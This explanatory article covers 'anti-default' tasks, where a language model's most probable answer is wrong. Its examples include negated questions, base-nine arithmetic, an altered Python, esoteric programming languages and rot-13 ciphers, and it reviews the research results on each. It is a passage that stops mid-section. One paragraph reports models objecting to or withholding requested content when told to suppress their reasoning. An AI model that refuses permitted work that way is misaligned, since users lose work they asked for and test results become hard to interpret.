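# Testing AI models on tasks where the most probable answer is wrong

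## What an anti-default task is and why language models have defaults

An anti-default task asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for something other than its most likely output. Three examples:

- Name the capital of France without using the word "Paris".
- What is not the capital of Spain?
- Run this program in a version of Python whose lists start at one. (Real Python counts list positions from zero.)

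The Paris example comes from Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) and the Spanish one from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026). The altered Python, called ThonPy, was invented by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) for *Reasoning or Reciting?*. None of these tasks requires obscure knowledge, but each has an obvious output that is wrong: "Paris", "Madrid", or whatever the program would print in real Python. That output is the model's default, the one it is most likely to give without instructions to do otherwise.

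On most tests the default answer is also the correct one, so a high score can come from a general skill or from repeating a common response. In an anti-default task the default answer is wrong, so repeating it doesn't earn a high score. In October 2026 Yoon and colleagues found that commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still often repeat their original answer after "not" is added to the question.

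### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model first gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. In the book's simplified four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

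The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Always taking the top candidate (greedy decoding) produces generic and repetitive prose, so most systems draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax, controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidate. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95.

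An instruction in the prompt is more text for the model to condition on, and it works only to the extent that it changes the scores of possible next tokens. The invented numbers below illustrate this for the first token of an answer to "What is the capital of France?", before and after adding an instruction not to say "Paris". For simplicity, they assume that the instruction lowers the score of "Paris" and leaves the other scores unchanged.

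| First token | Score | No instruction | "Paris" lowered by 2 | "Paris" lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 93% | 64% | 8% |
| The (city on the Seine) | 2 | 5% | 24% | 61% |
| I (can't say without that word) | 1 | 2% | 9% | 22% |
| Lutetia (the Roman name) | 0 | 1% | 3% | 8% |

Lowering the score of "Paris" by two points divides its odds by more than seven, but the model still says it in nearly two answers out of three, or every time under greedy decoding. Lowering the score by five points makes a compliant answer the most likely, but one answer in twelve still breaks the rule. Getting violations down to one in a hundred takes a little over seven points. If "Paris" had started with a score of 2, the same as "The", lowering it by two points would have been enough to bring it down to 8%. So an instruction can make the default answer less likely and still fail, and whether it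 fails depends heavily on the strength of the default, which Rana measures as "semantic pressure".

The default can also return partway through an answer. After a model writes "The capital of France is", "Paris" is again the most likely next word. Similarly, a model told not to use commas has to avoid them everywhere one would be natural. If each answer had a hundred such places, each with an independent 1% risk of a comma, only about 37% of answers would contain none.

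### Where the defaults come from

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, repeatedly adjusting it to raise the probability of the word that came next. The result is called a base model, and its defaults are the regularities of written text. It completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because that word usually follows, and it starts Python lists at zero because nearly all Python code does. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) builds on this fact, explaining language models' strengths and weaknesses by the problem their training posed: the prediction task, the texts and the architecture.

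A base model may not treat an instruction as an instruction. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the guidelines that human workers follow when writing questions about the highlights of a news story. The guidelines banned questions beginning with "why" and some beginning with "how". Of the model's outputs, 49% contained at least one banned question, and in about a quarter the model wrote more highlights. Writing more highlights is sensible for a text predictor, since a list of highlights is often followed by another highlight.

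In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying conflict as between two sources of information, the text a model was trained on and its prompt. They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In several winning entries, the prompt conflicts with a memorised sequence. One asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models favoured "fonder" more often. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the contest's eleven tasks.

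Instruction tuning is the second source of defaults, because it strengthens some of the base model's habits and adds others. Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They often train it on preferences too, rewarding whichever of two responses people (or another model) chose. This training turns a text predictor into an assistant, which is why today's chatbots follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did.

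The strengthening has a simple mathematical form. Preference training usually maximises a reward while penalising departures from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the known solution to that problem:

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β grows as developers loosen the penalty. If one response earns Δ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ). Suppose two phrasings start out equally likely, and annotators' slight preference for one gives it a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the favoured phrasing gets 73% of the probability shared by the two. With β at 50, it gets over 99%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still make a model almost always use a phrasing that annotators only slightly prefer.

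*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that annotators also tend to favour responses the base model was already likely to give, even among responses matched for correctness. Training on those preferences makes common responses more common. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found this effect in a small experiment with Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. They asked the base model and four tuned versions for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 7. The tuned versions deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more, and Meta's own tuned version answered "7" most of the time.

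Other habits seem to come from the tuning itself. Assistants often open with "Certainly!" and use bullet points, unlike most text on the web. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to answer questions without commas, or without the word "the". The tuned models gave much less thorough answers under these bans, while their base versions showed no systematic loss. A base model does not rely on the layout of a chatbot's answer, so banning part of that layout affects it little.

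How much variety a model loses, and at what stage, depends on its training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training, generating 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished assistants kept a little over a third of the base model's variety. In the version trained to reason in writing, the early stage of imitating example responses removed 62% of the original variety; those examples came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant learned from a wider mix, and the same stage removed 38%, with preference training removing another 23%. Some of the loss was harmless because it only reduced variety among wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the loss remained on a test of instruction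 following and 38% on a set of programming problems. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example responses can increase variety as well as reduce it.

A model can have a strong default and still depart from it when asked. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default can still switch when the user turns out to be vegan. Dierking and colleagues therefore measure what a model does unprompted separately from how well it departs from that on request. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. As the trained side came to dominate the models' unprompted answers, the models also became less able to argue for or choose the other side on request. The training signal was deliberately much more one-sided than that of a commercial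 assistant, so the result shows that this ability can decline as a default strengthens, but not how much it does in practice.

Many current systems are trained further by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. This produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text on which the answer depends. Once a model has written that Madrid is the city to exclude, "Madrid" becomes a less likely answer. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* found large gains on contest tasks when the prompt elicited written steps. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested longer reasoning on the same tasks and reports mostly flat or mildly positive trends for Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Reasoning models also have defaults. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Olmo's written reasoning,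 accuracy on hard tasks fell and the lost variety did not return, which indicates that the narrowing is in the trained model rather than a result of writing out steps.

### Four kinds of task

A *negative constraint* forbids the output from containing or doing something, such as using the word "Paris" or commas. A *negated question* adds a "not" to a familiar question, which makes the familiar answer wrong. In one entry in the contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". A *changed convention* replaces a familiar rule with another for the length of the task. ThonPy does this, as does another contest entry, in which π is redefined as 462 and the model must give its first digit. An *altered familiar problem* keeps most of a well-known puzzle, saying or picture but changes a detail that matters. For example, "Which is heavier,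 a kilogram of feathers or two kilograms of steel?" alters an old riddle whose answer is that they weigh the same.

These kinds involve different abilities. If a model answers "Paris" when its instructions rule that answer out, the error shows only that the instructions failed to suppress the word, and isn't evidence about the model's knowledge of geography. Failure to index a list from one, however, may be evidence about its programming ability.

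Anti-default tasks also differ from tasks that are merely hard or unfamiliar. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without writing out the steps is hard, but no particular wrong answer competes with the right one, so the errors vary. Learning the grammar of an invented language from a page of examples is unfamiliar, but there is no old grammar of that language to unlearn. On an anti-default task, the errors concentrate on one output. With two answer options, this can push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. McKenzie and colleagues found this on their negated questions, where small models scored near chance and many larger ones scored below it. Their explanation is that the small models could handle neither the plain question nor the negated one, while the larger models could handle the plain question and answered that instead. Human annotators agreed with the answer key on 98%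 of a sample, so the questions were not obscure.

A test can be both hard and anti-default. Researchers separate the two with a control version of the task, which leaves out the change so that the default answer is correct.

### What a failure could mean

Wu and colleagues explain why changing a convention should be informative. They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions that apply. When the task is running programs, list indices start at zero under the default w and at one in ThonPy. The reasoning procedure is the same in both, and only the pairing of inputs with outputs differs. A model that has learned the procedure should therefore do about equally well under either convention, while one that has learned the usual pairings should do worse when they change.

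If a skill is general, a model should still perform well when a convention changes, so a large drop in performance is evidence that the skill was not fully general. Much of this research relies on that inference. A skill is general here if the model can apply it in conditions unlike those in which it learned it, and some formal definitions of intelligence also rest on this ability. Wu and colleagues draw the graded conclusion from their results that general and memorised procedures exist side by side. Even this conclusion depends on the new convention having changed nothing else important, which could be false in at least four ways.

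The model may have misunderstood the task and kept using the old rule. Wu and colleagues test for this with a comprehension check, an easier question that shows whether the model has understood the change. For addition in base nine, they ask the model which number follows a given one. They admit that they rely on intuition to decide what counts as easier.

Alternatively, the altered task may be harder in itself. Sums in base nine have more digits on average than sums in base ten, and base eleven uses an extra digit symbol. A model asked for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues concede this, but add that relying on the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting.

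Unwillingness can look like inability too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports results on 100 prompts that told models to suppress their reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complied while objecting to the instruction on 17 prompts and withheld the requested content on 8. OpenAI's GPT-5 complied while objecting on 5 and withheld content on 16. Four other models almost never did either. Dierking and colleagues tried to distinguish inability from refusal by asking their retrained models which of two answers expressed the view in question. When a model failed to give the requested answer, it had usually failed to recognise it as well, so refusal explained only a small share of their cases. Those models had been trained with a method designed to narrow them, and the proportions could be quite different for other models.

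Lastly, the default may be a reasonable guess that the user made a mistake. In one contest entry, the model must repeat sentences exactly, and one of them contains "prios" where the writer plainly meant "priors". GPT-4 corrected the spelling, as most people who paste a sentence into a chatbot would want. "What is not the capital of Spain?" also looks more like a typing error than a real question. A person in doubt could ask what the user meant, but Jurafsky and Martin note that language models avoid clarifying questions and so act on wrong assumptions about what their users want. A test that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish such a guess from a failure to override the default.

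## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may have treated the word "not" as a typing error. That explanation is less likely when a task changes a convention, because the prompt states the new rule outright. Wu and colleagues built a set of such tasks in 2023 to test whether language models' skills are general or tied to the conditions in which the models learned them.

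### Eleven tasks in two worlds

In the notation f_w(x) for a task f with input x, Wu and colleagues call the conditions w a world. Most writing about a task assumes the same conditions, such as base ten for arithmetic or standard tuning for the guitar. Those conditions make up the default world, and a counterfactual world changes one of them. The prompt describes both the question and the world, and the model's answer h is the output it considers most probable:

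h(f, w, x) = argmax_y P(y | prompt(f, x), prompt(w))

The study compares how often h matches the correct answer in each world. The changed worlds aren't meant to be new. For example, mathematicians know about base nine, and list positions start at one in the programming languages R and MATLAB.

Each changed task includes a check of whether the model understands the new rule. A model that passes this check but fails the main task probably understood the rule but could not apply it.

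The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. For most tasks, they ran each model with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." The table gives percent accuracy with that instruction for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models. A range means the researchers tried several changed worlds.

| Task | What changes | Default | Changed | Check |
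|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine replaces base ten | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program* | Lists start at one | 82.5 | 40.5 | as above |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Word order | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions | 98 | 9–71 | 100 |
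| Drawing an object in code | Picture is turned or flipped | 86 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Tuning of the strings | 42.5 | 10–26 | 100 |
| Recalling notes of a melody | Key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61 | 96 |

*Without step-by-step prompting, on the 53 problems where the change matters.

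GPT-4 did worse in the changed world on every task, usually by a wide margin. The drawings show how this could happen despite a good score on the check. The prompt asked GPT-4 to draw an object with a line at the top of the picture, and to turn the whole picture upside down. In several examples, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left the house or penguin upright.

### A sum in base nine

In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, and the column to the left of the units counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35:

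1. In the units column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the nines column, 2 + 3 + 1 makes 6.

In base nine, 27 + 35 is 63, whereas in base ten it is 62. Converting the base-nine numbers to base ten confirms this: 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 35 is 3 × 9 + 5 = 32, and their sum is 57, or 6 × 9 + 3, which is written as 63 in base nine.

Base-nine addition follows the procedure children learn at school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 sums, chosen so that the base-ten answer was always wrong. GPT-4 solved 38.6% of them with step-by-step prompting and 23.4% without it.

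In the comprehension check, the model has to give the next number. The number after 28 is 30 in base nine but 29 in base ten. Half of the 200 questions use numbers that end in 8, like this one. The other half use numbers that end in 0, which have the same answer in both bases (21 follows 20). A model that counted only in base ten would therefore score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%, so their results on the sums, both below 1%, may show only that they never switched to base nine. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it correctly answered at least 80 of the 100 questions with numbers ending in 8 and could usually count in base nine, even though it could not reliably add in it.

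### ThonPy and rearranged chess

One of the programs in the study adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on of a list. Given the list [4, 88], it prints 88 in Python, where position 1 is the second item, and 4 in ThonPy, where position 1 is the first. The prompt includes an explanation of ThonPy's rule and ten lines of examples. The comprehension check consists of simple expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

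GPT-4 passed 90.9% of these checks but predicted the right output for only 24.8% of the test cases, compared with 73.5% in real Python. It may still have been applying the rule correctly most of the time, because a 9% error rate matters more in a whole program than in a single expression. If each lookup had an independent 9% chance of going wrong, eleven lookups would bring 73.5% down to about 26%, and a program that loops over a list can easily need that many. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 knew the rule but couldn't use it. The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret, since it passed only 25.9% of the checks.

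ThonPy is also slightly more complicated than Python. Negative indices, which count from the end of a list, work as they do in Python, and so do the keys of dictionaries (tables that look up values by name or number). A range of numbers starts from one by default but has the same upper limit as in Python. Subtracting one from every index would therefore give wrong results, so the model has to apply the right rule in each case.

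In the chess task, the model must say whether a short opening is legal. Normally White can advance the king's pawn and then move the bishop from f1 to e2. If knights and bishops swap starting places, f1 holds a knight and both white bishops are blocked by their own pawns, so the same opening is illegal. GPT-4 gave the new starting squares correctly every time, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

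Judging by that score, GPT-4 seems to have stopped relying on the ordinary board but failed to reason about the new one. Wu and colleagues chose openings that were legal from one starting position and illegal from the other, so a model that kept using the ordinary board would have scored far below 50%.

### Why reasoning and reciting can coexist

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for concluding that models both reason and recite. The first is that the changed-world scores, though low, were mostly above chance. In SET, a player looks for three cards whose colours, shapes, shadings and numbers are each either all the same or all different. The changed rule requires exactly two of the three numbers to match. GPT-4 had to pick the third card from the ten left on the board. It succeeded in 61% of cases, while guessing would have succeeded in about 10%. GPT-4 could hardly have scored that high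 from memory of the ordinary game alone.

The other reason is that scores under the default and changed rules tended to rise and fall together. Longer sums, less familiar chords and SET puzzles with fewer cards given were harder for GPT-4 under both sets of rules. Models that did better on the default version of a task also tended to do better on the changed version. Wu and colleagues conclude that some of the skill carries over, and that ordinary benchmarks remain useful.

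The correlation is weaker evidence than the above-chance scores. A model might recall a melody's third note in C major and then shift it to the requested key. Any mistake in recalling the note would carry over to the new key, so the two scores would be correlated even if the model had only memorised the tune in C.

Models with similar scores on a familiar task can also score very differently when one rule changes. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude all scored between 98% and 99% on base-ten addition. In base nine they scored 38.6%, 9.8% and 0.9%.

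Logic problems that the researchers had not altered also gave evidence of recitation. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether the premises are true, but all four models did better when they had separately labeled more of the premises true, and when the correct answer matched their label for the conclusion.

### Are the changed tasks harder, or only rarer?

The argument assumes that the two versions of a task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues tried to choose changes that met this condition, though they note that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base nine is the best place to test the assumption, because the study includes other bases for comparison. These are GPT-4's results with step-by-step prompting:

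| Base | No examples | One worked example | Sixteen worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in base eight than in base nine, and better in base sixteen than in base eleven. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does, because bases eight and sixteen are common in computing, while nine and eleven are rare almost everywhere. If longer numbers made a base harder, GPT-4 would have done worse in base eight than in base nine. If extra symbols did, it would have done worse in base sixteen, which needs six, than in base eleven, which needs one.

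The base-nine and base-ten questions also differed in how often they required a carry. The researchers used only base-nine sums whose answers differ from those of their base-ten counterparts. This happens only when some column carries, so every base-nine question includes a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten have none. This difference cannot explain much of the gap, because GPT-4 made so few mistakes in base ten that it must have solved at least 97% of the sums with a carry.

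Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-nine addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But sixteen examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 addition from scratch, so the first score probably understated what it could do in base nine.

When sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. Wu and colleagues suggest that the slower decline in base ten is further evidence that the model had memorised answers, because recalling an answer doesn't get much harder as the sum gets longer. A simpler explanation is that a sum is correct only when every column is correct, in which case doubling the number of columns should roughly square the accuracy. The square of 0.386 is 0.149, almost exactly the observed base-nine result. In base ten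 the same calculation gives 96%, so accuracy there fell faster than expected.

The choice of default is partly a guess. In the task about objects in a room, north has the coordinates (0, −1) in the default world, because most image software measures downwards from the top of the screen, but many charting programs measure upwards. PaLM 2 scored 84% in the supposed default world and 95% with north and south swapped.

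For addition, then, rarity explains the differences between bases better than difficulty does. The other tasks are less useful for separating the two explanations. ThonPy's exceptions make it more complicated than Python, and transposing a remembered tune adds a step. The guitar results fit either explanation, because GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, but its accuracy on the other tunings generally fell with their distance from the standard one.

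The tests can also overestimate general skill, because the training data may include some of the changed conditions and some changes are easy to undo. If a logic problem about dogs becomes a problem about headphones, a model can change the headphones back to dogs and recall the original answer. Wu and colleagues add that no one can rule out a prompt that would close the gap. They hypothesize that people could cope with the changed rules if given enough time.

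### What later models do

GPT-4's scores are for a model from March 2023. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the arithmetic data to test newer models. They divided each problem into stages, such as identifying what had changed and working out the consequence, and gave the models the correct results of earlier stages. They scored the final stage on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both wrong and missing items. GPT-5 scored 82.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4 and Llama 4 Scout 52.4. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's accuracy, and without a base-ten control version they don't show how large the gap now is. Across most of their eleven datasets, however, they found that models were good at recognising a changed condition and worse at working out its consequences. GPT-4's comprehension checks showed the same problem.

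Rewarding models for correct answers during training does not by itself remove the gap, at least in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the problems included rules that contradicted what the models had learned, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% and the larger one's from 74.8% to 41.2%. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on the familiar facts. The strongest current models are far larger, so these results are weak evidence about them.

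### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

More recent evidence about strong models comes from a different kind of change, in which the whole programming language is unfamiliar. In March 2026 Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 short programming problems, from adding two integers to classic algorithms. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges:

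- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change a cell by one, read or print a character, or loop.
- Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and the program can run across it in any of four directions.
- Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and does everything by applying functions to one another.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

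Each prompt included documentation for the language. The best score was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of corrections based on error messages. All nine problems came from the easiest of four levels, and no model solved a harder problem in any of the five languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average.

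Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to unfamiliarity. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they counted about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. But difficulty is a much stronger objection here than it was for base nine, because the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Adding two integers takes one short line of Python, while one working Brainfuck program for the same problem is 24,500 characters long.

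In reply, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. That comparison is inconclusive, since a system can be good at finding proofs and still lose track of thousands of Brainfuck symbols. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language whose complexity stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies.

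Even if unfamiliarity is the cause, the benchmark mostly doesn't test whether a model can resist a default answer. ThonPy looks exactly like Python, so a model that forgets the new rule will give the output the program would have in Python. Python habits don't suggest any particular Brainfuck program, so the failures varied. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, while in the other three languages between 70% and 100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

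Whitespace is a partial exception, because models do have a strong habit of writing visible text. Even when the prompt demanded only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they added introductions in English or the marks that chatbots put around code. The benchmark's interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected these answers, and every model scored zero. The language's usual definition ignores visible characters, so a more lenient interpreter would have accepted some of this text as comments. But the spaces between the words would still have counted as commands, and would probably have broken most of the programs.

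### Letting the model test its programs

Three months later the low scores had largely disappeared for the strongest models. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run their programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Whitespace, where every model had scored zero, became the easiest of the four languages, and three of the six agents solved every problem in it.

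In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. This let them name memory cells and reuse pieces that worked. The 24,500-character addition program came from such a generator, after Opus 4.6 had failed with a much shorter program written by hand.

Sharma and colleagues then prohibited generators to measure their effect. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's total fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the March test. That test's set-up differed in several ways, but the comparison suggests that the freedom to test programs raised GPT-5.4's total from at most five to 29, and that working through Python accounted for most of the remaining gain.

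Wu and colleagues proposed that a general skill should work about equally well under a task's usual rules and changed ones. By that standard, GPT-5.4 is still poor at writing Brainfuck directly. It solved 36% of the problems that way, against 100% in Python. It can still get nearly all of the problems solved, because it found a way to turn the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The difference between direct skill and getting the problem solved would also matter in any rerun of the base-nine test, since a model that can run Python needs only a few lines of code to add in any base.

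Telling weaker agents about the strategy did not help them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems after written advice to use a generator. It solved 64 when the researchers supplied ready-made Python components for building a generator, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from four to seven. The six models' scores are within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary programming test that uses real problems from Python projects, while their averages on the rare languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%.

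## Simple tasks whose correct answer is an unlikely string

Brainfuck is both rare and awkward, so a model's failures in it could come from either property. Simpler tasks make the two easier to separate. Reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether the result is a normal sentence or nonsense, and an ordinary computer program does equally well in both cases. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would not. Because training teaches a model to predict text, they expected three things to lower its accuracy, even when a fixed procedure determines the answer:

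- a task that rarely appears in the training text
- a correct output that is an improbable string of words
- an improbable input, though they expected this to matter less.

### "Own" and "owl" in a cipher

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, or "rot-13", which turns "own" into "bja" and "owl" into "bjy". Decoding "bjy" means moving each letter back 13 places, so b becomes o, j becomes w and y becomes l.

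McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a similar but surprising one, and encoded the result in rot-13. One sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded everything correctly except the last word, which it gave as "own". In other sentences, it turned "otters" into "others" and "chanted" into "changed". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

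Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, explains why this could happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the candidate is in English. Commonness matters because a model's estimates of fit are imperfect, whereas a perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero. In the invented example below, the right word, "owl", has a fit of 0.99 and the wrong word, "own", has a fit of 0.01, but "own" is a thousand times more common after "a bridge of their".

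| Coded word | Candidate | Fit | Commonness | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bja | own | 0.99 | 1,000 | 990 | over 99.99% |
| bja | owl | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | under 0.01% |
| bjy | own | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| bjy | owl | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 9% |

A small uncertainty about the cipher usually leads the model to the wrong answer when the correct one is "owl", but the same uncertainty does no harm when it is "own". For the model to give "owl" a probability of 99%, the fit of "own" would have to fall to about one in 100,000. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately, only that its errors should look as if it did.

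### Likely and unlikely sentences

For their main experiment, the researchers collected 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, which turned the bridge sentence into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words between the first and the last to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Other tasks gave similar results:

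| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The gap is smallest in the last row, where even the unlikely answers were real words. The article-swapping result is harder to interpret than the others because the input and output contain the same words in almost the same order, so they are either both likely or both unlikely. Further experiments suggested that the output's probability mattered more than the input's.

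The scores for likely sentences also reflect more than decoding, because a model that misreads a letter can work out the right word from the rest of an ordinary sentence. Counting scores have the same problem. GPT-4 was better at counting lists whose length is a common number, such as 30, than lists of 29, but a model that rounded a rough estimate would get 30 right without counting.

Changing "otters" to "others" may be a reasonable guess at what a user meant, like correcting "prios" to "priors". The same reasoning doesn't excuse counting 29 words as 30, because users who ask for a count want the exact number.

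When GPT-4 was poor at decoding a cipher, its answers were often unrelated to the message. Asked to decode a sentence about a university professor with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the formula, which favors the most common text when all candidates match the coded text about equally well. Another kind of error fits less neatly. With a shift of two, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is rarer than "decision", but the instructions were about ciphers, which made words on that subject more likely.

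Prompting GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its accuracy on ciphers, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of both the answer and the cipher. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three. It correctly explained that each letter must move back three places, but it answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It replaced the first nonsense word with a similar, more probable English word and correctly decoded the second, which resembles no English word.

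### Common and rare versions of one task

All 25 shift ciphers use the same procedure, but people write about some of them much more than others. McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can hardly explain that result, because 2 lies between 1 and 3. Frequency does not explain everything either, because GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13, by far the most common in the collection, than on shifts of 1 and 3.

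The other comparisons also paired a common task with a rare one:

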